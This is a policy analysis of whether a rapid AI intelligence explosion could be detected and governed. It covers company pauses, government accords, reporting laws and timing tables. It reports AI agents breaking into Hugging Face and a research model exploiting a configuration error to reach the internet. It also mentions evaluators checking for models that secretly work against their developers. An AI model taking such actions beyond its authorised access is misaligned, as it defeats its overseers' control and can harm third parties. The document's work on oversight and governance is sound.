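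If investors did become convinced, short-term bonds should react most. Suppose investors thought there was a 20% chance that money would become worthless within a year, because of either extinction or abundance. To compensate, the real yield on a one-year bond would have to rise by about 22 percentage points, but the yield on a 30-year bond by only 0.7. Central banks strongly influence short-term rates, but they would struggle to hide a jump that large. A vague rumour that raised the yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points would move yields about as much as an ordinary model release does, so nobody could tell the two apart.

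## Would an explosion that is visible or slow actually be governed?

To govern an intelligence explosion, a government would need a signal that research is accelerating, agreement on what the signal means, an authority with the power to act, and enough time to use that power. A visible explosion provides the signal and a slow one provides the time, but neither guarantees agreement or an authority with the power to act.

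The accidents of 2026 are the closest thing to a test of whether governments would act. On July 21, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and other companies soon admitted to similar incidents. This was an easy case for governments because it had a named company, a victim and an obvious wrong. An acceleration in AI progress could be harder to govern because it might harm nobody until it was nearly over.

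### Who acted in 2026, and how quickly

The delays in the table run from July 21, except for OpenAI's second pause, which followed a new incident on September 20.

| Response | Who acted | Date | Delay | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pause in training | OpenAI | By August 18 | 4 weeks at most | No |
| Second pause in training | OpenAI | By September 25 | 5 days at most | No |
| Channel for AI incidents | The US and China | September 25 | 66 days | Not on companies |
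| White House accord | The US government and six companies | September 29 | 70 days | No |
| Outside evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI and four research groups | November | About 4 months | No |
| Lawsuit against OpenAI | California | November | About 4 months | Only if California wins or OpenAI settles |
| Minimum standards under the accord | The six companies | Due January 31, 2027 | 194 days | No |

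OpenAI acted fastest. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on October 1, after an 11-day pause. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared on October 24, so people who followed the pause in the news didn't learn it had ended until about three weeks later.

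Anthropic slowed down without an accident prompting it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them.

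These pauses are useful evidence for people who expect an explosion to stay governable. Companies stopped valuable work within days or weeks, and no new law was needed. Investors didn't seem to mind. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. If companies will stop training because of a break-in, they might well stop for something much more frightening.

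But the companies chose when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. It also notes that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay on October 26 in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. So the best outside assurance that the delay is real comes from securities law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that setting an example is enough, because a company that races in order to lead responsibly also encourages its rivals to race.

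The delay also leaves much of the research loop running. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues, and in an explosion AI researchers could use it to keep making progress while the next big training run waited.

Governments took longer and asked for less. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord in which six companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to another law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Officials and companies were still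 setting dates on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists December 31 for hiring the auditor and January 31 for minimum internal standards.

The channel between the US and China followed a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. It might help one government warn the other about a runaway AI system, but it gives neither any power over a company.

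Existing law was more forceful but no faster. Baker Botts expects an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Both cases concern what companies have already done, and a lawsuit can easily last longer than an intelligence explosion.

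Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can now demand documents, test general-purpose models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers are substantial, but they took more than five years to put in place. The EU spent more than three years writing the Act, which came into force in August 2024, and the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2, 2026.

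### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 comes closest to covering internal research. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

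New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, but only from 2028. The EU's AI Act applies most of its duties to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in internal research or don't specify which indicators a company must report. California's law has the second problem. It requires a company to summarise its risk assessments but lets the company decide what to measure, so an accurate summary could leave out how fast its research is going.

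Incident-reporting deadlines don't help either, because they start when something goes wrong, and an acceleration in which every system behaves as intended would not trigger them. If an explosion lasted three months, California might receive one quarterly summary while it was happening.

Regulators may have more authority over AI systems used only inside a company than companies assume. In 2025, Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, some in force and some only proposed. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. But a regulator that relied on a broad reading might have to defend it in court during the explosion.

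### Agreeing on what the numbers mean

In 2026, computer break-ins drew a much stronger reaction than the acceleration of AI research. Four weeks after METR reported on Anthropic's faster progress, the White House announced milestones on audits, internal controls and unauthorised access to computers, but none on the pace of research.

The new evaluators at OpenAI have a similar focus. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers. Transluce and Goodfire will check the company's own alignment tests and analyse models during training. Evaluators with this access might well notice an acceleration, but measuring one isn't among the tasks ITPro describes.

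Officials would also have to decide whether a company that raised the alarm was telling the truth. People already disagree about whether Anthropic's calls for regulation are warnings or marketing. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to get rules that keep out competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees with Sacks, according to UA.News, because real regulatory capture tends to happen slowly and out of public view. An announcement that an explosion had begun would probably restart this argument, which could take months.

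Standard measurements would give officials less to argue about. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report to governments and outside auditors what share of research contributions comes from AI and how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. Those two figures could reveal the start of an explosion. To judge in advance whether one is likely, officials would also need to know how companies divide their research budgets and how much compute, data and slow experiments limit their progress.

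Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how they decide to give AI systems a larger role in research, who oversees those systems and what has gone wrong with them. They draw on *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) for this proposal, and also cite it in support of public funding for outside groups that can take such measurements.

Cunningham and colleagues mainly ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also want to know how much compute companies have used to train each model since 2024, because estimates of algorithmic progress depend on it. They think companies could share these figures without revealing much.

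One missing figure can change the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as an average weighted by spending:

g = S₁g₁ + S₂g₂ + S₃g₃

Each S is an input's share of the research budget, and each g is that input's growth rate in natural logarithms. The inputs are staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Suppose the first two triple in a year, while the third grows a hundredfold. Total research effort then grows 3.1-fold if running AI researchers takes 1% of the budget, and sixfold if it takes 20%.

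Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples that year in both cases. By the calculation in the section on timing, acceleration then sustains itself only if each extra point on the Epoch index raises research effort by at least 16% in the first case and 25% in the second. If the true gain were 20%, the company would be past the threshold in the first case and well short of it in the second. The two cases differ in a budget share that no company publishes.

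OpenAI proposes to publish a different number, called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The company calls it the closest thing to an IQ for models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. A regulator could fix that by setting a standard method, but would have to do so before decisions depended on the figures.

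### Who could order a slowdown?

No authority described so far has a ready-made power to tell a company to slow its internal research. A court might order a slowdown after a long case. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system that lets the government examine frontier models before their public release, but a company could run an intelligence explosion without releasing a model.

Amodei wants Congress to fill this gap. His proposals include mandatory tests by the government or licensed auditors, and evaluators who work inside each company with an employee's access, much as supervisors work inside banks. A regulator could stop a company from training or deploying a model above a certain level of capability until its safety measures had caught up. OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, to be raised as safety improves, but they didn't explain what government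 would do or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

Amodei's most specific idea is a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after a model's training ends. Amodei would like the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, and to let an agency extend the wait. He compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

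A fixed wait before each model can help build the next has a larger proportional effect as research speeds up. If a training run takes 90 days, a 90-day wait doubles the length of the cycle. If faster algorithms have cut the run to nine days, the same wait makes the cycle 11 times as long, and even a 14-day wait makes it about two and a half times as long. A 90-day wait would allow at most four cycles a year, however short the training run.

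The rule would have less effect on improvements that need no new model, such as cheaper ways to run the existing one. Researchers could also mislabel capability work as safety research, which is exempt and often hard to distinguish from it. An embedded evaluator could check for both problems, so the waiting period and the evaluators would be more useful together.

Chan and colleagues suggest other tools that a government could prepare in advance. It could limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period, arrange with data-centre operators to pause particular research jobs, write emergency plans, or run war games. They also warn that a government could misuse such powers to slow every company except a favourite. Cunningham and colleagues similarly worry that rapid change could briefly give political elites enough extra power to take over the institutions meant to check them.

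### Three, twelve and thirty months

The table shows how fast research would be going, compared with its normal pace, when a response arrived. It assumes that everyone learns immediately when the pace has doubled, and that someone then responds as quickly as in one of the cases above. In an explosion of N months, research reaches ten times its normal pace N months after full automation, following the smooth curve from the section on timing.

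| A response as slow as | 3-month explosion | 12-month explosion | 30-month explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's second pause (5 days) | 2.2 times | 2.1 times | 2.0 times |
| OpenAI's first pause (4 weeks) | 4.5 times | 2.3 times | 2.1 times |
| The signing of the accord (70 days) | Over 10 times | 3.1 times | 2.3 times |
| The accord's minimum standards (194 days) | Over 10 times | Over 10 times | 3.2 times |
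| The start of EU enforcement (24 months) | Over 10 times | Over 10 times | Over 10 times |

In a three-month explosion, only the companies would act in time. In a 12-month one, a government could get a voluntary agreement signed, but the standards promised in it would not be ready. A 30-month explosion would be long enough to complete something like the whole accord, and perhaps to pass a short law. Legislation can take less time than the EU's did. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, though the legislature had debated an earlier and stricter bill the year before.

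The assumption that everyone learns of the doubling at once is generous. METR's independent confirmation of Anthropic's acceleration came about 13 months after it began. A delay like that would outlast a 12-month explosion and leave too little time in a 30-month one, because the pace in that case doubles only after about 17 months.

A large jump at the moment of full automation would shorten all of these times. Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence arrives, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow. If a law already specified the measurement, the threshold and the consequence, a regulator might respond in days, as OpenAI did in September.

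### Arguments that fail together

Most of the five arguments for expecting a visible or slow explosion depend on how long the explosion lasts, which depends partly on compute. If one argument fails, the others are therefore less likely to hold than they would be if the five were independent.

A severe shortage of compute would slow the research down and give the company a reason to buy chips. The extra months would strengthen every other argument. If 50 insiders each have a 1% chance per year of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 12% over three months, 39% over 12 and 71% over 30. A rival four months behind would arrive after a three-month explosion had ended, but it could follow a 30-month one for more than two years. A company that releases a model every six months might release none during a three-month explosion, but it would release about five during a 30-month one, which would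 give customers and investors something to judge.

If compute turned out not to matter much, the company wouldn't need to order chips. Its research would also speed up quickly, leaving little time for staff to talk, rivals to catch up or products to reach the market.

Dependence between the five arguments makes both the very safe and the very dangerous outcomes more likely. As an invented example, suppose there is an even chance that compute limits research severely. Each argument has a 10% chance of failing if it does and a 70% chance if it doesn't, which makes 40% overall. The chance that all five fail is then 8%, compared with about 1% if the arguments were independent with the same 40% chance of failing. The chance that all five hold is 30%, compared with 8% if they were independent.

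Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition has cancelled $85 billion worth of American data-centre projects in three years. Such opposition may be able to delay an explosion that needs new data centres, but it cannot affect one that runs on chips already in place.

Some of these arguments can hold when others fail. Close rivals make an explosion harder to hide, but they also give the leader a reason to hurry. Leaks depend less on compute than the other signals do, because they are most likely before full automation, regardless of the chip supply afterwards.

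Reporting rules and embedded evaluators also depend less on compute, provided they are in place before the explosion starts. An evaluator working inside the company could report within days that the pace of research had doubled, even if the company had ordered no new chips. In a three-month explosion, the authority that received the report would then have about six weeks before research reached ten times its normal pace.
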